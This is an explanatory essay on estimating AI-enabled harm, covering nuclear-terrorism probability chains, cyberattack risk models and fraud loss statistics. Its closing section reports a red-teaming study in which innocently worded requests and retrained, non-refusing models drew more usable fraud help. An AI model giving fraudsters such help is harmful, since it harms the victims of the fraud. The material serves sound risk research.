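One case for putting global health first is that donors can see what their money achieves. Researchers can compare child deaths in villages with and without mosquito nets, but no one can count the catastrophes that an AI safety research grant has prevented.

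Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, grew up around comparing causes. Some of its members complain that AI has displaced those comparisons. 80,000 Hours used to be known for them but now concentrates on AI, and many people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. The critics accept that a neutral label makes it easier to find allies and influence governments, but they worry that people who keep quiet about their reasons for long enough will forget them.

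AI became a priority for the movement largely because it might kill everyone or ruin the long-run future. The critics point out that preventing petty scams is not important by that standard. They want anyone who claims that an AI project is the best way to help the world to compare it regularly with work on factory farming or on preventable diseases that kill children. This is a serious challenge to the argument that the use of AI for crime justifies prioritising safety work.

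Others in the movement think AI should replace the other causes. They argue that if most of what matters lies in the far future, no other cause has such high stakes, because AI affects both whether humanity survives and how well things go afterwards. Dividing money between causes makes sense when they are similarly important, or when each extra dollar soon does much less good than the last. They think AI is too far ahead of the other causes in importance for either reason to apply. Some of them also doubt that a pandemic or a nuclear war could cause extinction, because perhaps a thousand survivors could rebuild. Opponents answer that a disaster on that scale might prevent a full recovery, and would change how and when people build AI.

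A more direct reply to the argument for spending the money elsewhere is that AI may transform the other problems too. *The future will be weirder than that*, written for animal advocates, argues that factory farming could not plausibly persist after transformative AI arrives. If so, a campaign to change farming laws by 2045 may be wasted effort.

The reply is much less effective against causes that pay off quickly. If a mosquito net saves a child this year, that benefit doesn't depend on what happens with AI. The reply is also a weak argument for work on misuse, because it depends on AI transforming the whole world. People who find that convincing usually care most about whether humanity keeps control of the process, and they might consider even a gang destroying a city a minor concern.

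### Where the views part

The most factual dispute is over how much AI adds to what offenders can already do. Narayanan and Kapoor consider bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons was already online. But Amodei expects AI to give skill to people who have only the motive. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* finds that warnings like his rest on limited evidence.

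Some of the available tests also measure the wrong thing. In one study, OpenAI compared people who used a language model to look for biological information with people who used only the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of the comparison, but object that finding information is the easy part and that the study does not show whether AI helps anyone get a laboratory and materials. They also helped develop a method for measuring the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. In 2024 it showed that open models added little risk for finding software vulnerabilities, but substantial risk for fake intimate images. The result for vulnerabilities may well be out of date, because models have since become much better at finding them.

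People also disagree about how likely anyone is to complete every step of an attack, partly because some focus on the number of steps and others on the number of attempts. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that each step gives defenders a chance to stop the attacker, while Amodei emphasises how many people might try. Suppose an attack has five steps and each succeeds one time in ten, so one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. With 1,000 attempts a year, there would be one successful attack every 100 years on average. If AI doubled the chance of success at just two of the steps, there would be one every 25 years.

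How much weight to give rare disasters is partly a question of values. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements effectively ruled out an impact. They think estimates of AI risk are too arbitrary for governments to set policy by multiplying them by the potential damage. They also think governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

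The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, in one case by a factor of ten, and nobody concludes that nuclear war is safe to ignore. In early 2020 some people dismissed COVID-19 as a speculative danger because nobody had yet shown that it would spread as well in other countries as in China. These examples are a good reason not to treat an uncertain risk as zero, but a donor cannot use them to work out how many certain benefits to give up for a small chance of preventing a catastrophe.

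Finally, the views differ on which work reduces the harm, although almost everyone favours measures such as independent audits of AI developers and protection for whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect secure infrastructure to help against misaligned AI as well as criminals, while the AI Futures Project thinks it will stop working once AI becomes capable enough.

Some measures against one danger could make the other worse. Publishing powerful models gives defenders access to the best tools and keeps control of AI from concentrating in a few companies. But if one of those models turned out to be superintelligent, publishing it could make it impossible to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict. They cautiously favour open models for now but want governments to be ready to change course.

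## How the likelihood of a chain of harm is estimated

The number of steps in an attack and the number of attempts are different parts of the same calculation. The chance that a single attempt gets all the way through a chain of harm is:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given", so every term after the first is a conditional probability. For the gang that wants to bribe an insider at a nuclear site, the relevant number is the success rate of gangs that have already made a fortune from fraud. This is probably higher than the rate for gangs in general, because these gangs have money and have shown that they can run a large crime without getting caught.

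Engineers use the same rule to estimate the risk of accidents. They made important progress in formalising it in the 1970s, at first to study nuclear reactor safety, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), by a committee of American experts. They traced the paths that could lead to an accident and assessed each step. The numbers for nuclear terrorism come largely from judgement, because nobody can test the theft of nuclear material over and over, as an engineer can test a pump to see how often it fails. Informed people have reached very different answers.

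### One in a million or one in nine

In *Atomic Obsession*, the political scientist John Mueller (2010) argues that people have worried far too much about nuclear weapons since 1945. He lists twenty obstacles a terrorist group would have to overcome to build a crude bomb from stolen uranium, which he considers the most likely scenario. For example, the group would have to corrupt insiders without any of them talking, and keep a skilled team loyal for months or years while the police searched for them.

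Mueller gives the terrorists an even chance of overcoming each of the twenty obstacles, which he considers absurdly generous. Their chance of overcoming all of them is then (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. If their chance at each is one in three, which he finds more realistic, their overall chance is about 1 in 3.5 billion.

He also reports a calculation by Michael Levi, who has written on how to defend against nuclear terrorism. Levi imagined only ten barriers and gave the terrorists an 80% chance at each, which makes their overall chance of success 0.8^10, or about 11%. That is more than 100,000 times Mueller's one in a million. Levi argued that even a group with such wildly favourable odds at every step might decide that a nuclear plot was not worth trying, and he did not intend the 11% as a prediction.

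Part of the gap comes from how finely each of them divides the task. Mueller says his list could be longer, because several of the obstacles are really two or three tasks. If he split every obstacle in two and gave the terrorists an even chance at each half, their overall chance would fall from one in a million to one in a trillion, even though the task was the same. If he merged the obstacles into ten pairs and gave them an even chance at each pair, it would rise to 1 in 1,024. To split an obstacle without changing the answer, he would have to raise the chance for each half to about 71%, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. This adjustment is easy to forget because "fifty-fifty" sounds like a reasonable guess for any task.

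The rest of the gap comes from the guessed probabilities. If the terrorists had an 87% chance of passing each of Mueller's twenty obstacles, they would succeed about 6% of the time. Few people could say with confidence whether a determined group has a 50% or an 87% chance of keeping a particular secret, yet using 87% instead of 50% at every obstacle makes the estimated chance of success about 60,000 times higher.

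### Steps that depend on each other

Mueller multiplies together twenty equal probabilities, one for each obstacle, which is correct only if getting past one obstacle doesn't make getting past the next any more or less likely. He tried to choose obstacles for which this is roughly true. He admits that some are linked but thinks this hardly matters, because even a thousandfold increase would only raise the overall probability from 1 in 3.5 billion to 1 in 3.5 million.

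However, allowing for a thousandfold increase may not be enough. Suppose 99 out of 100 attempts come from groups with a 50% chance of getting past each of the twenty obstacles, and the other comes from an exceptionally capable group with a 90% chance at each. The average chance at the first obstacle is still about 50%. But the capable group gets past all twenty about 12% of the time, which raises the overall chance from about 1 in a million to about 1 in 800. Most of the ordinary groups fail early, so capable groups make up more than three-quarters of those that get past the tenth obstacle. A 50% estimate is therefore too low for the later obstacles.

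Links between steps can also make success less likely. If guards notice that uranium is missing, every later step becomes harder, because police in several countries start looking for it and governments offer rewards. Mueller relies on this when he describes the later obstacles.

Defences can fail together too. The National Academies describe how an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through three layers of alarmed fencing at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee in 2012. They reached a building that held enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of bombs before a single guard confronted them. If each fence independently stopped nine intruders out of ten, only one in a thousand would get past all three. But the site had combined a new alarm system with the old one to save money, which produced about ten times as many false alarms. When staff stop taking alarms seriously, all the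 fences become less effective at the same time.

### Other routes and repeated attempts

An estimate based on one chain is also too low if it leaves out other routes to the same end. Mueller's twenty obstacles apply to one route, but a group might instead steal a finished weapon or get one from a government. He thinks these routes are even less likely to work. In general, though, the chances for different routes add up, and attackers can choose the one that looks easiest. This is another difference from engineering, where equipment failures are not deliberate.

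People may also try more than once. If each of n independent attempts has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Mueller considers hundreds of attempts unrealistic but can imagine a dozen or so. With twelve attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 1 in 87,000 using his even-chance figure and 74% using Levi's figure.

Mueller expects repetition to help terrorists less than the formula implies, because each failed attempt shows defenders a weakness they can fix. The number of attempts also depends on the odds of success, since a group that thinks it will almost certainly fail may prefer an ordinary bomb.

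### Bunn's model

Matthew Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, separates the number of attempts from the chance that each succeeds, and allows for several routes. Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, assumes in his main example that two groups in the world are capable of nuclear terrorism. Each has a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a nuclear weapon or the material for one, which gives 0.6 attempts a year. He then assigns probabilities to four routes:

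| Route | Chance that the group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft with help from insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Purchase on the black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Any route | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

One attempt in five therefore yields a weapon or enough material to make one. Bunn gives the group a 40% chance of turning what it has into a working bomb, and then a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. The chance that an attempt ends in a nuclear explosion is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056, or about 1 in 18.

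With 0.6 attempts a year, the annual probability of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or about 3.4%. Over ten years it is 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10, or about 29%. Bunn puts the damage from an attack at $4 trillion, so the expected loss is about $1.17 trillion per decade. (Two of the formulas printed in the article contain slips, but these results follow from the values he lists.)

His estimate that each group has a 30% chance of trying in a given year is on the high side given the evidence. He counts three to six known attempts to acquire a weapon or material over the previous fifteen years. If those were all the attempts, and two groups were active for most of that time, each group had a 10% to 20% chance of trying in a given year. He reaches 30% by assuming that many attempts went undetected. Using 10% to 20% instead would lower the ten-year risk from 29% to between 11% and 21%.

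The evidence on the routes is also thin. Bunn knew of no confirmed attack on a nuclear site by terrorist outsiders who clearly meant to steal weapons or material. Insiders had stolen material, but terrorists did not appear to have prompted any of the confirmed successful thefts. None of the known sales of stolen material seemed to involve a real buyer. This may be because the police catch only the incompetent sellers, but Bunn admits that his estimate of a 20% chance of success on the black market may seem too high.

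Bunn says that nobody can reliably calculate the risk, because the factors are too uncertain and volatile, and that informed observers had put it anywhere from 1% to 50% over a decade. He also warns that the choice of model usually matters far more than the numbers in it, but he does not try to measure that uncertainty. His 29% estimate matches the average answer in a poll of security experts by Senator Richard Lugar, which Bunn says is a coincidence.

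Bunn thinks the model is still useful because it makes people state their assumptions and lets them compare policies. In one example, better security at nuclear sites halves the success rate of thefts, makes black-market purchases 40% less likely to succeed, and discourages a fifth of attempts, which together cut the ten-year risk from 29% to 14%. In another, counterterrorism removes a fifth of the groups and makes the rest 40% less likely to succeed. Bunn says this would cut the risk to 9.4%, but he used the annual probability of an attack instead of the probability that an attempt succeeds. The correct figure is about 15%. The error makes counterterrorism look considerably more effective than guarding the material, although the two examples reduce the risk by almost the same amount.

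The National Academies likewise see risk analysis as a way to find the parts of the problem that people can act on. One theme they find across decades of work is that the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material is among the most effective barriers to nuclear terrorism. Bunn's practical reason for concentrating on that step is that governments know where the material is while it is in storage, but once someone has stolen it, it could be anywhere.

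### What two decades without an attack show

No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon in the twenty years since Bunn published his model. If the risk was 3.4% a year, as his model implies, the chance of twenty years without an attack was 0.966^20, or about 50%. On Mueller's figures, that chance was almost 100%. So someone who began by thinking Bunn and Mueller were equally likely to be right should now favour Mueller by only two to one.

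The same record is much stronger evidence against the highest estimates. Mueller reports that in 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, from terrorism or any other cause, at 20% a year. If he had been right, the chance of no such explosion in the nineteen years since would have been only about 1%. The political scientist Graham Allison wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not "on the current path". Mueller points out that if no attack happens, Allison can always say that the path changed.

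The earlier steps are a better test of Bunn's numbers, which imply about twelve attempts to acquire a weapon or material in twenty years, each with a one in five chance of success. The chance that all twelve would fail is only about 7%. So if no group has obtained enough material for a bomb since 2006, that is much stronger evidence against his numbers than the absence of an explosion. But a group that had the material would try to hide it. His numbers may also have been right in 2006 and become too high later, because governments have improved the security of nuclear material, as he recommended.

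In *A Response to the Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, Allison (2009) replies to Mueller by appealing to expected harm. During the Cold War, he writes, people thought a nuclear war unlikely but still did everything feasible to prevent one, because it would have been so catastrophic. Bunn similarly calculates that even if the chance of an attack were only 1% over ten years, the expected loss would be $4 billion a year, enough to justify many precautions.

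This argument is good if the true probability is near 1% but poor if Mueller is right. With Bunn's 0.6 attempts a year and $4 trillion of damage, a success rate of one in a million gives an expected loss of about $2 million a year, which would hardly pay for the guards at one large site. Multiplying by the consequences therefore does not settle the matter while estimates of the likelihood differ so much.

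Mueller still supports securing stocks of bomb material around the world and keeping reliable inventories of them, because these measures are fairly cheap. He objects to treating the threat as urgent and spending heavily on it. He also calls his calculation tentative, and notes that Levi generally preferred not to put numbers on something so complex and poorly understood. The twenty obstacles are more useful for showing that something possible can be extremely unlikely than for estimating how unlikely nuclear terrorism is.

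### From what AI can do to what people do with it

Small improvements from AI at many steps of a chain would compound. If AI raised the terrorists' chance of overcoming each of Mueller's twenty obstacles from 50% to 55%, their overall chance of success would rise almost sevenfold, though only to about 6 in a million. If it gave the same help with just five of the obstacles, their overall chance would rise by about 60%.

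To estimate AI's effect on real crimes, researchers have to infer what offenders will do with a model from what it can do. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides this task into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

**Plausibility** is whether a system can do the harmful task at all. Testers usually act as attackers and try to make the model do it, which is called red-teaming. They can do this before the model's release, while there is still time to add safeguards. But if they fail, they cannot be sure the model lacks the ability, because a better prompt or extra tools might have brought it out. Goldstein and Sastry mention a study in which telling a model to take a deep breath improved its performance. They suggest leaving a safety margin by counting a model as capable if it comes close enough that further training could make up the difference.

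**Performance** covers how well and how reliably the system does the task, what it costs, and whether it does better than other tools. In one study that Goldstein and Sastry describe, MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The study attracted much attention from policymakers, but it did not compare the chatbot with a search engine, so it could not show that the chatbot gave the students any advantage over one. Later studies that made this comparison had less clear results.

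Researchers can sometimes test how well an AI system performs in the real world. In one experiment, they sent letters to about 7,000 American state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few per cent less often. This suggests that someone could use AI to fake public opinion, but it does not show how many people will try. For more dangerous tasks, a realistic experiment would require giving the system to criminals, which would be unethical.

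**Observed use** is what offenders actually do with the system. AI companies can look for misuse in their users' requests, journalists can investigate, and researchers can collect reports of incidents. What they find may differ from what the testers feared. In the 1980s, American government analysts worried that the Soviet Union would use publicly available encryption code to break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide their activities. Observation has its own bias, however, because offenders try to avoid being seen, and those who get caught may be less skilled than the rest.

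Each stage provides evidence about a different part of the calculation. A successful plausibility test shows only that AI might help with a step. A good performance test can suggest how much AI raises the chance of success. Observed use is the best evidence of how often people try, but it is available only after the harm has begun, and may never be available for attacks that have not happened before.

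### The SaferAI cyberattack models

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risks, and several other organisations tried to turn test scores into estimates of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in six steps.

They began by choosing nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. They then described the expected yearly harm from each kind as a product of four factors:

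expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

To estimate the chance of success, they broke each attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of fourteen hacking tactics. The attacker has to succeed at every step included, and the probability of each is conditional on the one before. Third, they used past cases, security reports and expert reviews to estimate all four factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help.

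In the fourth step, the researchers chose two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, to measure how capable an AI system is. Cybench consists of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. In the fifth step, experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tests of a given difficulty. Finally, the researchers repeatedly drew a random value for each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplied the values together, which produced a range of possible totals.

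A panel of human experts made estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The researchers invited 43 people and nine accepted. The nine made their estimates, discussed their disagreements in an online workshop, and then estimated again. Each had to provide 50 estimates with reasons and ranges, and the process took so long that the researchers did not repeat it for the other scenarios. Instead, they had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

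| Attacker | Attack | Expected harm with the best AI of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing and invoice fraud | Higher, with the largest increase |
| One to three criminals | Stealing data with bought passwords, then extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| Group of about ten criminals | Flooding a company's website with traffic | Higher |
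| Group of about ten criminals | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized company | Higher |
| Group of about ten criminals | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| Leading hacking organisation | Sabotage of a smaller electricity company | Higher |
| Leading hacking organisation | Sabotage of a large electricity company | Higher |
| Top cyber unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons maker | Lower |

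Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Expected harm rose much further when the researchers assumed an AI that could solve all the tests.

The increases in seven of the nine scenarios are weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the researchers selected only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The two decreases are also doubtful. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible, but Murray and colleagues think that part of the decrease came from the method. The original estimates without AI often included a small chance of very large values, which raised the average. The simulated experts tended to leave these out, so the average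 fell even when they thought that AI made little difference.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. Their probabilities differed by no more than 6% on average. The simulated experts sometimes gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack. These differences multiplied, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times as large. The other eight scenarios may therefore understate the effect of AI, although this comparison covers only one kind of attack and nobody knows whether the human experts were right.

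The human experts had trouble too. One gave a figure for a world with AI that was a third of the figure for a world without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The experts whose answers were furthest from the group's average were not always the ones who expressed the most doubt.

Some other simplifications make AI look more harmful. The models assume that attackers can use everything the AI is capable of, with no safeguards in the way, and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. The estimates could also be too low, because the experts may have given too little weight to rare attacks that cause enormous damage, and the models leave out new kinds of attack that AI might make possible.

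Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the rough comparisons may help people decide which defences to work on first, and they publish the figures so that other experts can say exactly where they disagree. That seems a fair view of the models' uses. Their finding that AI helps most with phishing is consistent with the simpler observation that language models are good at writing personal messages.

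The figures are also out of date. The researchers took the best AI systems available in October 2025 to be Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks, and a version of OpenAI's Codex, which found 12.5% of the flaws in BountyBench. Developers have since released much more capable models. Attackers' current abilities probably lie between the two levels the researchers modelled, and may be closer to the higher one.

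The method estimates how much AI changes something that already happens, so it works poorly for attacks that nobody attempts today. This is the hardest problem in estimating chains that end in catastrophe, and a newer set of scores would not solve it. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If there are no such attackers today, multiplying their number by any uplift still gives zero. Someone would have to guess how many people would start trying once AI made it feasible, and records of past attacks contain almost no evidence about that.

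## How much AI adds to fraud

Several agencies add up the losses that fraud victims report, but none can observe how much criminals would have stolen without AI. It helps to start with the tasks a fraudster has to do and which of them AI makes cheaper.

### The stages of a fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes how cryptocurrency investment scams work. These scams cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other kind of fraud. A stranger contacts the victim by text message, social media or a dating app and introduces them to a group of supposed experts. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading site, which shows fake profits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then disappear. The scammers have to choose victims, pose as someone else, keep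 up a conversation, get paid and launder the money.

AI can help criminals choose victims by reading thousands of public profiles and picking out promising targets. This helps most with targeted fraud, such as impersonating a chief executive, where the criminal has to find out who can approve a payment. A scammer who texts everyone and waits to see who answers has less use for it.

AI has probably cut the work and expense of fraud most by making identities easier to fake. Bureau, a company that sells fraud checks, claims in a report covered by Mint (2026) that convincing fake identities used to take time, skill and money, and that generated documents, deepfakes and cloned voices mean they no longer do. The fakes are not always good. The FBI describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips do not match the voice, or a cough can be heard but not seen.

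**Contact.** Language models write fluently in many languages and can run continuously. According to the FBI, investment scammers use them to produce thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its recipient. However, much of this fraud comes from criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to work. A gang that pays no wages saves less by replacing its workers than a normal business would, though it still has to house and guard them.

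By making conversations cheaper, AI also makes more people profitable to defraud. Suppose that conversations with a certain group of people cost a scammer $20 each in labour, and that one in 200 brings in $2,000 (these numbers are invented). The average conversation brings in $10, so the scammer loses money and leaves the group alone. If AI cuts the cost to $1, the scammer makes an average profit of $9 per conversation.

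The victim still has to hand over the money. The Federal Trade Commission (2026), the American consumer protection agency, reports that some of the most expensive impersonation scams begin with a false warning about the security of the victim's account, often in a bank's name. The scammers then persuade the victim to move their savings somewhere supposedly safe. AI can make the caller more convincing, but the bank can still delay the transfer or ask the customer about it.

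Other payments have to be collected in person. A chatbot may be able to persuade a pensioner to buy gold bars, but someone has to pick them up from the house. In 2025 the FBI received about 725 complaints about scams in which a courier collects gold or cash, with losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint.

**Laundering.** Criminals often move stolen money through mule accounts, which are in the names of other people, real or invented. The company Bureau flagged about 1 in 170 applications for new accounts as suspected mules. The places these applications came from hardly changed over five quarters, which the company takes as a sign of permanent recruitment networks. AI can forge the documents for opening an account, but it cannot stop a bank from freezing it or a mule from keeping the money. Cryptocurrency avoids some of these problems, and more than half of the losses reported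 to the FBI in 2025 involved it. Instant bank transfers also help criminals, with or without AI, because they leave banks less time to intervene.

### What people report losing

*The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's March testimony to Congress, puts reported fraud losses for 2025 at $15.9 billion. The FBI's total is higher, partly because it includes frauds against businesses. Adding the two would count some losses twice, since the FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI.

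| Year | Losses in the FTC's database | Losses reported to the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $3 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 2021 | over $6 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 2022 | nearly $9 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 2023 | over $10 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | over $12 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | $15.9 billion | $20.9 billion |

Both totals grew fastest in percentage terms in 2021 and 2022, before criminals could have made much use of ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Something other than chatbots must therefore have caused a lot of the growth. AI could still have had a large effect since then, because the earlier causes may have faded as AI replaced them. In dollars, the FBI's total rose most in 2024 and 2025.

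The FTC says the main reason for the rise is a sharp increase in the number of people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. A fairly small number of people who lose their life savings can raise total losses more than millions of people who lose $50. About half of the 2025 total came from investment scams.

The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private group that handles consumer complaints. Allowing for unreported fraud, the FTC estimates that American consumers may have lost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, roughly sixteen times the reported figure. This estimate depends heavily on how much money was lost by victims who didn't complain. People who lose large sums are probably more likely to complain than people who lose small ones.

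However, a study by the research firm Javelin found that American scam losses fell by 45%, from $19.5 billion in 2024 to $10.7 billion in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Study finds AI fraud losses decline, but the risks are growing*. Losses from identity fraud, which Javelin counts separately, stayed at about $27 billion. Suzanne Sando, who wrote the study, warns that "reduced losses do not mean reduced risk", because scammers are increasingly stealing information they can use later. The number of victims whose details criminals used to open new accounts did rise, by 31% to 5.4 million.

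Sando may be right, but her explanation does not reconcile the study with the complaints. Javelin's figure for scams is lower than what people reported to the FTC and its partners, even though most victims report nothing. Different definitions could account for part of the gap. If Javelin's sample included few people who lost $100,000 or more, it could also have missed the losses behind the FTC's increase. Mastercard, TransUnion and other companies that supported the study sell fraud checks, so they had a commercial interest in its warning.

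### Where the $442 billion comes from

News reports and companies often say that fraud cost the world $442 billion in 2025. Mint attributes the figure to Bureau, which took it from a threat assessment by INTERPOL, the international police organisation. But Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* quotes INTERPOL as saying that under-reporting makes the cost hard to estimate and that "one estimate" gives this total. In an account of its fraud summit, INTERPOL names the Global Anti-Scam Alliance as the source.

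The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's figure of $442 billion comes from a consumer survey. For its *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025), the Alliance questioned 46,000 adults in 42 markets, and 23% said they had lost money to scammers. It worked with Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. Feedzai's *5 Key Takeaways from the GASA Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025), published in early October, gives the $442 billion as the loss "in the past year". That year must have begun in 2024, so the figure cannot be the total for 2025.

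Surveys reach victims who never report the fraud, but a few answers can greatly affect the result. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *State of Scams New Zealand Report* is based on a 15-minute online questionnaire completed by 1,000 people. In a country with 4 million adults, each person in a sample of that size represents 4,000 adults. If one respondent claims to have lost $100,000, the national estimate rises by $400 million, whether the claim is true, exaggerated or a typing error.

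The totals are unstable. The previous edition, Global Anti-Scam Alliance (2024), put worldwide losses at $1.03 trillion. If both totals were right, losses would have fallen by 57% in about a year, while complaints in America rose. The Alliance has since changed its method. In *Measuring What Matters*, it promises stricter checks and clearer loss calculations for 2026, and says it is aiming for the most defensible number rather than the highest.

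### Why the totals do not isolate AI

None of these totals separates the losses that AI caused from the rest. The FBI has come closest, by counting complaints related to AI for the first time in 2025. It received 22,364 of them (about 2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (about 4% of all losses).

The FBI's label only means that a complaint mentions AI, so it misses victims who never realised that a chatbot had written the messages. It can also include complaints that mention AI for a different reason, such as a fake investment in an AI company. The FTC has taken action against firms that lied about how much money their AI products would make for customers. A complaint about such a firm would get the label even if nobody had used AI to commit the fraud.

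The FBI says many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved. Its evidence is that scams with a reported link to AI cost victims $632 million, while all investment scams cost them over $8 billion. But the gap would look the same if most of the scammers had not used AI.

The average loss in complaints that mention AI was about $40,000, compared with $21,000 for all complaints. Much of the difference arises because complaints that mention AI are more often about investment scams, which cause large losses even without AI, so it doesn't show that AI doubles the damage. Within investment scams the averages are closer, at about $145,000 for complaints that mention AI and $118,000 for all complaints. In romance scams, complaints that mention AI had the lower average, at about $30,000 compared with $40,000.

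Scaling up the FBI's numbers does not help with this problem. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) estimates that online crime cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, and that fraud using AI cost $6.3 billion. Both estimates are about seven times the FBI's figures, so the second adds no information about AI beyond the FBI's original $893 million. The Federation also says that AI "added another" $6.3 billion, although the FBI's total already includes the complaints it labels as related to AI.

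INTERPOL (2026) makes the bolder claim that fraud enhanced by AI is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. Even if the ratio is accurate, it measures how much AI adds only if the criminals being compared are otherwise alike. The best-organised gangs may have been the first to adopt AI, and they would have earned more than their rivals even without it.

Better evidence would come from comparing similar frauds with and without AI. When police seize a gang's computers, they could record which tools it used, and how many people it employed and how much it stole before and after adopting AI. When an AI developer bans a group of fraudsters, banks could check whether payments to the group's bank accounts fall, and how soon they recover. Researchers could also compare countries by language. If fraud rose most in countries whose languages foreign criminals used to write badly, that would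 suggest AI caused some of the rise.

Nobody has put such data together, and the records are scattered among banks, developers and police forces. In America alone, at least 13 federal agencies work against scams, largely independently of each other, according to *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026) by GAO, the investigative office of Congress.

### What models tell a would-be fraudster

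Another approach is to test the models directly. Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, measured how much language models help someone who asks for advice on committing fraud (*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, 2026).

With help from police and policy experts, the researchers wrote three scenarios: a romance scam, the impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. Each had three versions, for an unskilled criminal, a criminal with technical skills, and an organised group. They divided every crime into six stages, from planning to scaling up, and wrote two questions for each stage. They worded each question in two ways, one in which the user openly says that he wants to commit fraud and one in which he gives an innocent reason, such as preparing a presentation on security.

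The researchers put the questions to fourteen models and collected 20,088 responses. Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded each response from 1 to 6 on two scales. The first measured how usable the material was, with 2 meaning generic information and 4 meaning something ready to use. The second measured how far the information went beyond a web search, with 2 meaning basic search results and 4 meaning detailed guidance that included troubleshooting.

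| | Usable material | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Graded 1 or 2, all models | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| Graded 4 or higher, all models | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Graded 4 or higher, models without safeguards | 22.5% | 10.7% |

Two of the fourteen were open-weight models that someone had retrained to stop refusing requests. They were much more likely than the average model to write something ready to use, but only slightly more likely to give detailed guidance. Both were small, so they may not have contained much information useful for fraud. One response from an uncensored model received a 4 for helping to write backstories for fake dating profiles, though it also advised the user to be "authentic and honest".

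Innocently worded requests scored an average of 0.86 points higher for usable material than openly fraudulent ones. Standard jailbreak instructions made no measurable difference. Mai and colleagues conclude that, without great effort to get round the safeguards, fraudsters got relatively little from models that they couldn't find out for themselves.

This conclusion is reasonable for the help they tested, but a criminal's chance of getting what he wants is probably higher than 5.6%. The average includes responses to people who announced that they were planning a crime. A real fraudster would learn to hide his plan, or switch to a model that does not refuse. He can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5.6% chance of producing something ready to use, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 68% of the time. Attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a question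 once will often refuse it again, but the researchers did see the same model refuse a question in one run and answer it in another.

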